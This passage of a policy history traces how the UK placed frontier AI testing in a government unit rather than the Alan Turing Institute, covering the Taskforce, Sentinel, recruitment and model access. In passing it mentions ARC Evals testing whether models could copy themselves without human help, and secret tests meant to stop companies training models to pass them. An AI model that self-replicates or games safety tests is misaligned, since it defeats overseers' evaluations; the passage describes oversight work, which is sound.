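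The nearest thing to an official account of the Turing's place came in November 2023, when Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Mian how strong the new institute's relationship was with outside bodies such as the Turing. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript of the session, records his reply that the Turing was "absolutely one of" the organisations whose work the government should build on. He then mentioned events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK. He described the Turing as one of several outside partners, and Butler did not ask why the government had not put the work there.

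Mian said the state needed its own capability because companies rushing to market should not be the only ones to test their models, and because the science of evaluation was too new to develop without public money. These are good arguments for public funding, but they don't require the testers to be civil servants. He made them nearly eight months after ministers first announced the unit.

### The Turing's response

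The Turing publicly welcomed the Taskforce. Doug Gurr, the institute's chair, provided a quotation for the government's press release, so he must have known about the announcement in advance. He congratulated ministers on an "exciting investment" and looked forward to "continuing to work with all the relevant partners" on new applications of AI.

Smith was more specific. According to UKAuthority, a public-sector news site, he said that the Turing had supported this kind of sovereign capability and that it was now "to be taken forward by the taskforce". This seems to describe a handover. He may have meant only that the institute had done the early work and would continue alongside the new unit, but he did not ask for a leading role. He also said that it was vital to understand the models' limitations and "very real risks".

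Neither statement is good evidence of what the two men thought in private, because the state provided most of the Turing's income and a chair is unlikely to complain in a minister's press release. The statements do show that the institute chose not to contest the decision in public when it had the chance, and that its leaders understood the Taskforce as ministers then described it, as a programme to develop and use AI. Nobody had yet offered anyone the job of testing frontier models, so Gurr and Smith were not giving up a claim to it.

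### From sovereign capability to safety

The Taskforce's purpose changed between 24 April and 18 June. In the June press release, the government said that "a key focus" for the Taskforce in the coming months would be safety research before the summit. The Taskforce would study the risks of AI and help develop international standards, and companies had agreed to give it early or priority access to their models. The government no longer included the public-service pilots, prominent in April, in its description of the Taskforce, although ministers still spoke of growth and better services.

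The turn towards safety probably came in late May or early June. Ritchie and colleagues report that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and that they discussed existential risk and suggested Britain could lead an international summit. On 30 May all three executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June, and by the 18th he had appointed Hogarth, who had publicly called for caution, to chair the Taskforce. The order of events suggests the meeting influenced Sunak but does not prove it, and some of his advisers may have wanted a safety unit from the start.

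Later that year, according to a UK Parliament transcript, the chair of a Lords inquiry on LLMs told Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, that the government had "seemingly shifted" its approach since March. The change was not complete until November, when the safety work became the AI Safety Institute and DSIT kept the rest of the work.

This sequence weakens speed as an explanation for the decision in April. Ministers were in a hurry that spring, but to keep up with other countries and get AI into public services. They could not have chosen a department to get safety tests ready for a summit they had not announced and perhaps had not thought of. Speed is a much better explanation for why the unit stayed where it was in June. By then it had money, an official in charge and a chair, and the summit was only months away. Moving the work to the Turing or to a new laboratory would have used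 up some of those months. Even *A New National Purpose*, in which Blair and Hague proposed such a laboratory that June, called for the government to speed up the initiatives it had already announced.

Ministers also disbanded an older advisory body, the AI Council, which met for the last time on 21 June. The minutes of the AI Council (2023) record DSIT's plan to replace it with individual advisers whom it could consult as needed, a "more flexible" arrangement. DSIT invited the members to become advisers, but the Turing's chief executive lost a standing seat on the council in the same week that the Taskforce gained a chair who reported to the prime minister.

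### The case against the rush

The day after Hogarth's appointment, the procurement law specialist Albert Sanchez-Graells published a blog post, *What's the rush*, objecting to almost every part of the government's approach. He thought ministers were spending on research and industrial policy while leaving the regulators meant to carry out the white paper underfunded. He found no mention of the Taskforce in the white paper and wondered whether officials had put the policy together in under a month. He also asked whether one unit could build sovereign capability while researching safety, and whether £100 million would cover both.

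The government had announced the Taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh in March, so he was wrong to suspect that the plan was less than a month old. But the Integrated Review Refresh supports his larger point, because it left the Taskforce to write its own mission. His question about the two purposes was good, and the government eventually answered it by separating them.

Sanchez-Graells could find no open competition for the chair's appointment, and the chair had invited people to get involved through a Google form advertised on Twitter. He feared that this could break the rules on procurement, subsidies or recruitment, though he did not identify an actual breach. He also recalled the scandals over protective equipment bought during the pandemic. The shortcuts that make a unit fast under the Vaccine Taskforce model also make it harder for outsiders to see how it chooses people and spends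 money.

He blamed the hurry on politics and called the summit an "entirely arbitrary deadline" that Sunak wanted to meet before an election. Clifford gave the government's best reply in November. He told MPs that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it. OpenAI had little competition at the time, and he doubted that it or its rivals would wait so long again. He expected much more powerful models in 2024, and nobody, including the companies, could say in advance what they would be able to do. Even if the summit date was arbitrary, the government did not control when companies released their models, and if Clifford was right, a testing team that took two years to set up would miss the next ones.

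That is a strong argument for building a testing team quickly in the summer of 2023, but it does not justify announcing £100 million in April for a unit without a mission. In April, Donelan had argued only in general terms that Britain needed "to act now" to stay ahead.

Lawrence, who was then interim chair of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, supported the complaint about regulators. He wrote in his June letter to the technology secretary that the priority should be to empower existing regulators. Mian later answered the complaint by saying that regulators such as the Information Commissioner already had powers over harms from the use of AI, and that the gap was in the safety of the most advanced models. On that view, the Taskforce was doing work that no regulator did. But regulators still had to cope with a new technology on their existing budgets, which was the part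 of the complaint that Sanchez-Graells cared about most.

He also pointed out that the government was spending £31 million on a separate, academic-led centre for responsible and trustworthy AI, and asked how it would avoid paying for the same research twice. The government funded this centre in the same few months, so a general distrust of academics is unlikely to be why it kept the Taskforce in DSIT, although it may have distrusted the Turing in particular.

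## June 2023: the proposal to replace the Turing's AI work with a new laboratory

On 13 June 2023 Blair and Hague recommended that the government wind down the Turing's work on AI and fund a new national laboratory, Sentinel, to test and control advanced systems. Ministers had announced the Taskforce's £100 million seven weeks earlier, so the recommendation cannot be why they put the unit in a department. But it is the fullest public case from 2023 for taking AI work away from the Turing, and the proposed laboratory was the main alternative to a government unit.

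According to the proposal, the people who understood the most advanced AI mostly worked for companies, and the government's advisers had missed both transformers, the design behind LLMs, and LLMs themselves until ChatGPT was in the news. The Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". Lack of money was not the whole reason, because Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, a group that builds open-source language models, had made a lot of progress on low budgets. Modern AI work would require so many staff changes at the Turing that the proposal was for the government to start again elsewhere. The Turing could concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of real things, such as power grids, kept up to date with new data.

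### Companies, advisers and the Turing

The claim about companies was well founded. Times Higher Education cited an analysis that credited Google DeepMind with the vast majority of the top AI papers by UK-based researchers in 2020. According to the essay on Muffett's blog, only one of the 25 people on the Turing's three advisory boards worked for a frontier AI company in 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about LLMs, gave the only talk on generative AI at the Turing's main conference in 2023. But any new team would have had to recruit from the companies, whether or not the Turing employed it.

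The criticism of the advisers was accurate but out of date. The AI Council's first memo on LLMs came in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. An academic who knew the council's work told the essayist that its members had been telling the government there was "nothing novel about the transformer". By April 2023, however, the council had proposed its proving ground for testing models before release, which is close to what Blair and Hague wanted from Sentinel. Their acknowledgements include Marc Warner of the company Faculty, who was among those who worked on that proposal, but they still recommended dissolving the council.

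They offered very little evidence about the Turing itself. They gave no figures for its research, and supported the claim that it had fallen behind with a link to a post in the newsletter of the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI section. The earlier record supports a weaker version of the claim, since the Turing had done little research of its own on LLMs.

### Mila and EleutherAI

Blair and Hague pointed to a ranking that put Mila 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers. One of their report's authors had worked on it with an analytics company, Zeta Alpha. They admitted that such measures have "significant limitations". They did not say where the Turing ranked or what either institute spent, so a reader cannot tell how much more Mila got for its money.

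Mila also had a head start. It grew out of a university research group that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, set up in the 1990s, whereas the Turing opened in 2015 to work on data science. Many of Mila's researchers are professors at Montreal universities, so its success is evidence against the idea that the Turing failed because it relied on academics with university jobs. It suggests that the choice of people and subject mattered more.

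EleutherAI is a better comparison in one respect, because it worked on LLMs and started from almost nothing. Volunteers founded it in 2020 and within two years had trained some of the largest language models available to download. But companies gave them much of the computing power, so their small budget understates what the work cost. They also had a single aim, while the Turing had to serve universities, government departments and industrial partners. EleutherAI still shows that a few capable people could learn to build LLMs without a national institute's income. The Turing could probably have supported a similar group if its leaders had made this a priority.

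Blair and Hague then argued almost the opposite about Sentinel's budget. DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google, and they thought having no new laboratory would be better than funding one too small to matter internationally. The Turing's entire income in 2022–23 would have covered DeepMind's costs for less than three weeks, so closing the Turing's AI programmes would have paid for very little of Sentinel. The two positions may be compatible if good research is cheap but frontier work is expensive. In that case, though, money explains more of the Turing's weakness than Blair and Hague allowed.

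### Research and testing

A laboratory can test AI models without leading in building them. Blair and Hague accepted this when they said that Sentinel should assess the frontier of AI rather than advance it. But they had judged the Turing by its contribution to cutting-edge research, which is only indirect evidence of how well it would have tested other people's models.

Some evidence suggests that the Turing could have contributed to testing. The panel that reviewed it for EPSRC named work on verifying the fairness of AI models as an example of internationally leading research. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Turing also worked with Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues on the 2024 interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, whose scientific lead came from Mila. But checking a model for bias is different from testing whether it can help someone make a weapon, and one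 researcher's involvement in the report doesn't show that the Turing had a testing team.

A weak record on LLMs was still a reasonable cause for concern. Testers have to decide which abilities to look for before anyone knows a model has them, and an institute that had paid little attention to LLMs was likely to guess worse. Testers also need to know how to get a model's best performance, for example by training it further or giving it software tools. If they do this badly, they may report that a dangerous model is safe. In 2023 most people with this experience worked for AI companies.

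Blair and Hague thought the Turing would need so many new staff that reform was not worth attempting, but they did not consider how the institute employed people. Many of its researchers were part-time fellows who already had university posts, so it could have replaced them more easily than an employer whose staff were all permanent. Governance was a bigger obstacle to reform. The founders, five of them universities, appointed most of the trustees. The universities also had veto rights, and the change would have taken money from their own academics.

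### What Sentinel would have done

Sentinel was to be a physical laboratory in the public sector. Its scientists would develop ways to examine advanced models and contain dangerous ones, keep Britain's understanding of AI close to the companies', and look for alternatives to LLMs that people could more easily understand and control. They would keep some of their tests secret, because companies could otherwise train their models to pass them.

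Blair and Hague also wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of a British and eventually an international regulator. They compared it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They argued that regulators would have to do research to know what to regulate, because AI was changing so quickly. Companies could begin by pledging to open their models to Sentinel, and international law might later oblige the larger ones to join. The plan was much more ambitious than AISI, which had no power over whether a company released a model.

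The proposal set four conditions for the new laboratory, Sentinel, and called them "red lines", meaning that the laboratory would probably fail if the government ignored any of them. The conditions are also a useful test of the unit ministers actually built.

| Condition for Sentinel | The Taskforce in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money to work at the frontier, and freedom to work with companies quickly | £100 million over two financial years, or about a twentieth of DeepMind's annual budget; companies had promised early access to models | Met in part |
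| Freedoms like ARIA's, and the ability to recruit top technical staff | Normal government rules, with a promise of delegated authority; some success in hiring researchers | Legal freedoms lacking; recruitment met in part |
| A technical expert in charge, such as the head of a frontier laboratory | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about AI for years, with an Oxford machine-learning researcher as research director | Met in part |
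| High information security, to prevent leaks and contain dangerous models | Government security arrangements; no known facility for holding a dangerous model | Met in part |

The Taskforce did not fully meet any of Blair and Hague's conditions. By their standards it should have failed, but they had set the conditions for a larger job. A team that tests models on a company's own machines does not need DeepMind's budget and has less need of a secure place to keep the models. The conditions on legal freedom and leadership are harder to dismiss, because a small testing team also has to hire quickly and understand its work.

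### The option of an independent laboratory

ARIA was the model for Sentinel's freedoms. Parliament had created it as a separate public body, exempted it from freedom of information law and the usual procurement rules, and limited ministers' power to direct its research. A laboratory on these terms could have set its own pay and bought computing power without a full public tender. It would also have been more independent of ministers than the Taskforce was, which might have made its findings more credible when they embarrassed the government. But it would have faced less public scrutiny, a serious drawback for a body that would keep some of its tests secret.

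The other drawback was how long Sentinel would have taken to set up. The government announced ARIA in February 2021, Parliament passed the law creating it a year later, and the agency formally began work in January 2023. On the same timetable, Sentinel would have opened in about May 2025, eighteen months after the summit. Ministers could have shortened the wait by starting the team inside DSIT and moving it out once a law creating Sentinel had passed. The need for speed was therefore a good reason not to wait for Sentinel in 2023, but a weaker reason never to create it.

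Blair and Hague supported both the Taskforce and the proposed laboratory, Sentinel. They thought the government was "right to have created" the Taskforce and wanted it to spend its first months working out where it could be most useful, while Sentinel did the research on safety. They also wanted the Taskforce to have more independence than an ordinary unit in a department. Its head would report directly to the prime minister, and new legislation would, if necessary, free it from normal constraints. It would also be exempt from the Treasury's way of assessing spending, which they thought required researchers to know in advance what they would discover.

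Five days later the government announced Hogarth's appointment and made safety research a key focus of the Taskforce. In effect, this gave the Taskforce part of the job Blair and Hague had intended for Sentinel. No known government statement explains why ministers did not also create the laboratory. They may have thought they no longer needed one.

### The replies

Adrian Smith, the Turing's chief executive, rejected what he called "ill-informed comments" about the institute. He told Times Higher Education that the Tony Blair Institute, which published the report, had not sought a wide range of opinions. The report's acknowledgements partly support him. They name 18 people, including three from DeepMind and several academics who work on policy or economics, but nobody from the Turing. However, three of the 18 came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society,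 so the consultation was not limited to industry.

Smith defended the Turing as an adviser and a convenor of experts. He said that the government needed a "trusted adviser" on AI, that the Turing was "uniquely placed" to provide technical advice, and that ministers should invest heavily in AI research. In the comments the magazine published, he did not point to any work on frontier models that his critics had overlooked or offer to take on the testing they wanted Sentinel to do. He was due to leave in September, which may have made it harder for him to commit the institute to a new programme.

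Some investors welcomed the report's criticism of the Turing, but a person could evidently want to replace the institute without wanting a laboratory for AI safety. Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, a post by a speaker at an event to mark the report's publication, praised the report's "much-needed assessment" of how bodies such as the Turing had failed. The speaker was not neutral, since the report's acknowledgements include Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital, the investment firm behind Air Street Press. He also disagreed with the fears behind Sentinel. He wrote that nobody had shown how existing AI could lead to a system bent on destroying the world, and he thought the government was right to rely on existing regulators.

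Academics mostly objected to the wider change in policy rather than to this proposal. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had worked on the AI Council's April paper, condemned a "tech bro takeover" of AI policy, according to the essay on Muffett's blog, and accused the government of ignoring cutting-edge work in universities. If she was right about the universities, Blair and Hague had underestimated them. But the council had said in that paper that large technology companies dominated the field because of the resources it required.

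### Whether the authors influenced ministers earlier

The people behind the report could have influenced ministers before they published it. Blair and Hague named Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth as its authors. Macon-Cooney was the Tony Blair Institute's chief policy strategist. Phillips had reportedly advised Downing Street on science and technology under Boris Johnson. That job would have given him useful contacts, but it is not evidence that he advised Sunak's ministers on the Taskforce.

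The two politicians had also published a joint report on science and technology in February 2023, a month before ministers first announced the Taskforce. In it they criticised how ordinary public laboratories worked and called for expert advisers close to the prime minister. Ministers may have picked up a general preference for small, powerful units from that report, but there is no known evidence that it turned them against the Turing.

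Some of what Blair and Hague recommended in June happened soon afterwards, but mostly for reasons that predated their recommendations. The AI Council met for the last time eight days after they called for its dissolution, when its members' terms were already ending. The Taskforce's chair reported to the prime minister, as Blair and Hague had wanted, but ministers had already promised this in March.

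### What happened to the plan to wind down the Turing's AI work

The government did not carry out the recommendation. Ministers would have had to persuade the Turing's funders to withdraw the money, and EPSRC had begun its review of the institute a month earlier. The chair of the review panel, Nick Jennings, had helped to write the AI Council's April paper. In December 2023 his panel advised EPSRC to continue the core grant at no less than £15 million a year, on four conditions: new governance, a clear account of what the Turing's strategy would achieve, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan.

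The panel had better evidence than Blair and Hague because it interviewed the institute's staff and partners and examined its programmes. It agreed with them that the Turing's governance had to change but thought the institute could be reformed. But it was judging the whole institute, including its work on health and the environment, and good work in those fields does not resolve the complaint about frontier AI. The panel also found no agreement on how the Turing should relate to DSIT or the new AI Safety Institute, and asked for a clear statement of who would do what.

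Calls to replace or rebuild the institute continued. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank* (2025) reports that the Centre for British Progress wanted a completely new board and a chief executive with defence experience. The Turing's funder, UKRI, again preferred reform. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the findings of a 2026 midterm review, praised the institute's science but asked for clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money.

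## June to October 2023: recruiting AI researchers into a government department

When Hogarth arrived as chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to advise Donelan. By late October the Taskforce had a research team preparing demonstrations for the AI summit.

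The team's growth is good evidence that AI researchers would work for a government department. Ministers could not have known this when they announced the unit, because DSIT had almost no record of hiring them. DSIT was also at least as short of specialists as the Turing at the start, which weakens the argument that ministers passed over the Turing because it knew too little about LLMs.

### Counting the researchers

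The Frontier AI Taskforce measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. It reported over 50 years in September, after 11 weeks, and 150 years on 30 October. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, a later progress report, called this total the unit's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

The Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers, according to an undated ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). The unit used that name only from September to early November 2023, so the answer probably dates from then.

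| Date | Total experience | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 years | No known figure |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 years | 14, in the ministerial answer from about this time |
| Early 2024 | 168 years | 23 |
| May 2024 | No known figure | Over 30 |

The total improves on a headcount by giving more weight to experienced people, who can start testing a model sooner than beginners. But it counts part-time and full-time staff equally, so a professor with 20 years' experience who came in one day a week would add more to the total than five full-time engineers with three years each.

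The Taskforce did not define frontier AI experience either. If the 150 years belonged to the 14 researchers in the ministerial answer, they averaged nearly 11 years each. Transformers date from 2017, so nobody could have worked on LLMs for that long. The Taskforce must have counted older machine learning work or included people the minister left out, such as part-time advisers.

By early 2024 the researchers' average experience had fallen to about seven years. Two experienced researchers had left by then, and some of the new staff were probably more junior. Such changes are normal in a growing team, but they make the rise in total experience from 50 to 150 years in seven weeks a poor guide to how quickly the unit was hiring.

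Going from one researcher to 14 in about four months was still quick, but the team was small even by the department's standards. In December Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, told MPs that about 120 of its roughly 2,000 staff worked in dedicated AI teams, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The Turing could have housed a team of 14 without changing much else.

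### Hogarth and Ilott

Hogarth started recruiting on the day of his appointment. He wrote on Twitter, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety", and asked specialists to say how they could help. Someone with no connection to the Taskforce copied the appeal, under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many users worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

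By September the team's first recruits included people who had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and at three AI safety groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a corporate race towards "God-like" AI, which probably made him credible to them. Some may have joined because of him rather than because the unit was in a government department, so he might have attracted them to a charity too.

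Hogarth took the job without pay, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), and agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. One stake was in Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive".

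In September 2023, the chair of a Lords committee asked about the investments of Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce. Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, replied in a letter published by Parliament that she had gone through his direct and indirect holdings with him in detail. She would not publish their agreement, citing commercial sensitivity, so Parliament could not check her answer for itself.

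Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, knew how to get decisions out of the government, which few AI researchers do. He had run the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street and, before that, led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth praised his ability to recruit good teams and thanked Sunak for releasing him.

The Taskforce's researchers and civil servants worked side by side. According to a written statement on the UK Parliament website, a senior DSIT official oversaw the civil servants and reported to Munby. This presumably left the researchers more time for research. The government could have lent Ilott to the Turing, but he would have had less authority over other officials there.

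### Outside partners and computing power

The Taskforce got much of its early expertise from other organisations. Before the summit, it worked on risks with ARC Evals, which had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. At the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf led work on how AI might affect cyber-attacks. She had previously run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined the Taskforce on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society.

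By 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partners:

- ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, which study the risks of advanced AI
- Trail of Bits, Advai and Faculty, which are technology companies
- Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and RAND, a research institute
- the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenMined, non-profits that work on how people govern and share access to AI

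The Turing was not on the list. No British university was either, so its absence doesn't prove distrust. But when the Taskforce needed help urgently, it mostly went to specialists in testing or in particular dangers.

The partnerships also weaken the case for putting the work in a department. Most of the partners were private companies or non-profits, and the Turing could have worked with them with the same money. The Taskforce did not publish the value of the contracts or how it chose the partners, so it is hard to tell whether being in government helped it reach agreements faster.

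The researchers first used computing power from 10DS, the Downing Street data science team. Hogarth said this would let them adapt existing models through further training and study how models work internally. He wanted government researchers to have the same resources as those at the leading companies. In the longer term, the Taskforce planned to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer it had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol establish. DSIT was therefore willing to put an expensive national AI facility in a university while keeping the researchers in Whitehall.

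### Pay

No salary from a 2023 Taskforce advert is known. The earliest known figures are from about January 2024, when AISI advertised jobs at £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. The average civil servant in London earned about £39,000.

DSIT paid these salaries by adding a large allowance to an ordinary government salary. The person in charge of testing models' safeguards, for example, would get a base salary of £54,710, set by civil service pay bands, and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. Civil service grades therefore limited specialists' pay much less than they appeared to. The Treasury presumably agreed to the allowances, since it is ultimately responsible for civil service pay (Institute for Government, *Civil service pay*), but no known document sets out the terms.

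The allowance was worth less than the same amount of salary because it did not count towards the employer's pension contribution. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UX Engineer* (2024), an advert for someone to design AISI's testing software, offered £85,000, half of it as an allowance. DSIT would pay £11,473 a year into the engineer's pension, which is 27 per cent of the base salary. The same rate on the full £85,000 would have been £22,950.

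The best comparison with the Turing is a job advert that Oxford's computer science department published on 29 March 2023. *Research Associate in Benchmarking Large Language models* (2023) advertised for two researchers to spend three years testing what models like ChatGPT could do. The Turing was paying for the posts, and Wooldridge was one of the two professors in charge.

| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
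| Turing-funded researcher at Oxford, March 2023 | £35,308 to £43,155 |
| AISI specialists, about January 2024 | £85,000 to £135,000 |
| AISI staff below senior leaders, 2026 | Up to £145,000 |
| World-leading researchers at AI companies, 2023 | Up to several million dollars |

The lowest salary AISI advertised in January 2024 was about twice the highest on offer at Oxford. The comparison is not quite fair, because Oxford wanted people who had recently finished a PhD or were about to, while AISI wanted some recruits to lead teams. But an engineer with several years at an AI company would probably not have applied to Oxford at that salary.

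The advert also shows that the Turing was funding research on evaluation before the government announced the Taskforce's £100 million. Applications closed at noon on 24 April, the day of that announcement. The researchers would study abilities such as common-sense reasoning and problem-solving, rather than whether LLMs could help with weapons or cyber-attacks. They would work at Oxford, so even for testing LLMs, the Turing was funding a university project.

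The Turing was not bound by civil service grades, so it could probably have offered higher salaries than DSIT. No known rule would have stopped its trustees from paying researchers the market rate, as they did senior executives, although a funder could have attached conditions to a grant.

Money was the more practical limit. Twenty researchers on £135,000 each would have cost £2.7 million a year before pensions and tax. That was 18 per cent of the institute's core grant, but only about 5 per cent of the Taskforce's £50 million a year. If ministers had given that budget to the Turing, it could have matched DSIT's pay and possibly exceeded it. The Turing would therefore have struggled to pay for the team from its existing income, but pay was not a reason to put the team in a department.

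### Part-time academics

The Taskforce's first research director, Yarin Gal, remained an associate professor at Oxford. He was also connected to the Turing through a fellowship that the institute had set up with UKRI and the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, described in the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*. His project was on making AI safe and robust. *Yarin Gal*, a biography on the website of the Peruvian university UCSP, lists his Oxford, Turing and AISI positions together.

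Other academics joined him. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) described his role as consultative. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of neuroscience, became a research director in early 2024. The talent argument is therefore weak for academics, because the Turing already had links with the same universities and with one of the same researchers.

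Some of the early appointments were brief. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. In October 2023 the Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, to work on AI's effects on society. By February she and Hogarth had agreed to collaborate in some other way, partly so that she could continue her own projects. The government had the same problem as the Turing when it used people who had other jobs.

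The main difference was in the staff who worked for these academics. In an early advert, *Senior Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for at least four days a week for at least six months, with part of each week in the London office. It was open to secondments. By August 2024 it wanted at least 12 months. Many of the Turing's fellows, by contrast, reportedly worked there no more than a couple of days a week.

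A Turing fellow usually had their own project, whereas AISI's engineers were to run and improve tests that the whole organisation needed. Gal could keep his post at Oxford because other people would be at AISI when he was away. This difference came from how DSIT designed the jobs. A charity like the Turing could have hired on the same terms, and ministers could have made those terms a condition of a grant.

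### What slowed recruitment

Hogarth gave two different accounts of how hard it was to hire. In September 2023 he told TIME that neither the budget nor competition from technology companies had been a barrier, because a group of researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. Less than eight weeks later, in his second progress report, he called persuading leading researchers to join the government "the hardest challenge" the Taskforce had faced. He wrote that pay had risen sharply and that the companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn.

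The accounts may describe different people, since the first recruits were probably those who most wanted to come, and senior researchers at the large companies had more to give up. He also had reasons to make both claims, because sounding optimistic would encourage applicants and stressing the difficulty would make the unit's growth more impressive.

Government rules caused some of the delay. Treasury controls, the department's ordinary accounting and civil service recruitment rules still applied to the Taskforce. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates that recruitment, for help. AISI explained that leading AI specialists were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

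The law lets the commission exempt appointments from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The commission allowed AISI to hire a small number of people for certain types of role without open competition, provided it held several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on its appointments. The commission later raised the number and offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

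This exemption came too late to explain how the Taskforce hired its first researchers. The Taskforce may have relied on secondments, short contracts or individual exemptions in 2023, but no known document gives the legal basis for each appointment. The later exemption does, however, show that the normal process was too slow for the people AISI wanted. As a charity, the Turing had an advantage here because it would not have needed the commission's permission.

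Staff have described the bureaucracy only in general terms. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to become a research director, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that government friction eased in many ways during his two years there. In his experience, officials gave the institute more freedom once it had produced results. The Taskforce started with no results to show, so it presumably had to rely more on Sunak's support.

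### Why researchers joined

Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI for the British government in October 2023. *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes her as saying that a body representing the public should decide how to govern AI, and that the body had to be outside the companies. She later told TIME that only governments could make such decisions legitimately (*Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025), which is a reason to work for a department rather than the Turing, a charity that is also outside the companies.

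Irving is even clearer: "But I did join AISI because it was in the UK government!" He believed governments had a large part to play in coordinating AI companies and the rest of society. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice, so the chance to influence government attracted him more than the research did. He was surprised by how much useful research people could do outside the companies.

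He thinks some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A charity with enough money could also be that kind of organisation, which is an argument for the alternative.

Leung's and Irving's accounts come close to supporting the talent argument, because both left well-paid jobs and gave reasons specific to government. But they are only two people, both senior, and they spoke after joining, while encouraging others to support or join AISI. Irving accepted his post in December 2023, after the Taskforce had become AISI. None of the early recruits is known to have compared the Taskforce with the Turing or to have turned down a job there.

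Influence over policy was the only attraction the Turing would have struggled to match, even with the same budget. Within days of starting in 2024, Irving was helping to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. The Turing's researchers could also advise officials, and had briefed them on LLMs, but they depended on officials asking them.

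## June 2023 to 2024: access to company models and classified knowledge

Sunak got the AI companies to promise access to their models in May 2023, a month after ministers had funded the Taskforce. Access therefore can't explain why ministers originally put the Taskforce in a department, unless they already expected such an offer, and they did not mention one in March or April. It could explain why the work stayed in DSIT once safety testing had become the Taskforce's main job, but only if the companies or the security agencies were willing to share with a government unit what they would have kept from the Turing.

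### The promise of "early or priority access"

TIME gives the fullest account of the May meeting. After a polite discussion of the economy, Sunak told the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that he wanted to talk about risks, and each agreed to let his government test new models before release. TIME's sources also remembered him asking why the three had signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement came out about a week after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or the sources had confused two conversations.

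In *PM London Tech Week speech*, given on 12 June, Sunak (2023) said the companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He had just mentioned the Taskforce but did not name it as the recipient, and he gave no dates or technical terms for the access.

Because the companies had promised early "or" priority access, a company could have kept its word without ever showing the government an unreleased model. Early access means seeing a model before the public does, but priority access could mean little more than good service on a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. By September the Frontier AI Taskforce was calling the commitment "deep model access", which went beyond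 anything Sunak had announced.

According to TIME, officials had agreed the wording with the companies but not the details. They then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. With the weights, testers could have studied how a model worked internally and moved it to secure government computers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments, some of them undemocratic, would have asked for the same. Officials dropped the request after concluding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat window, and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

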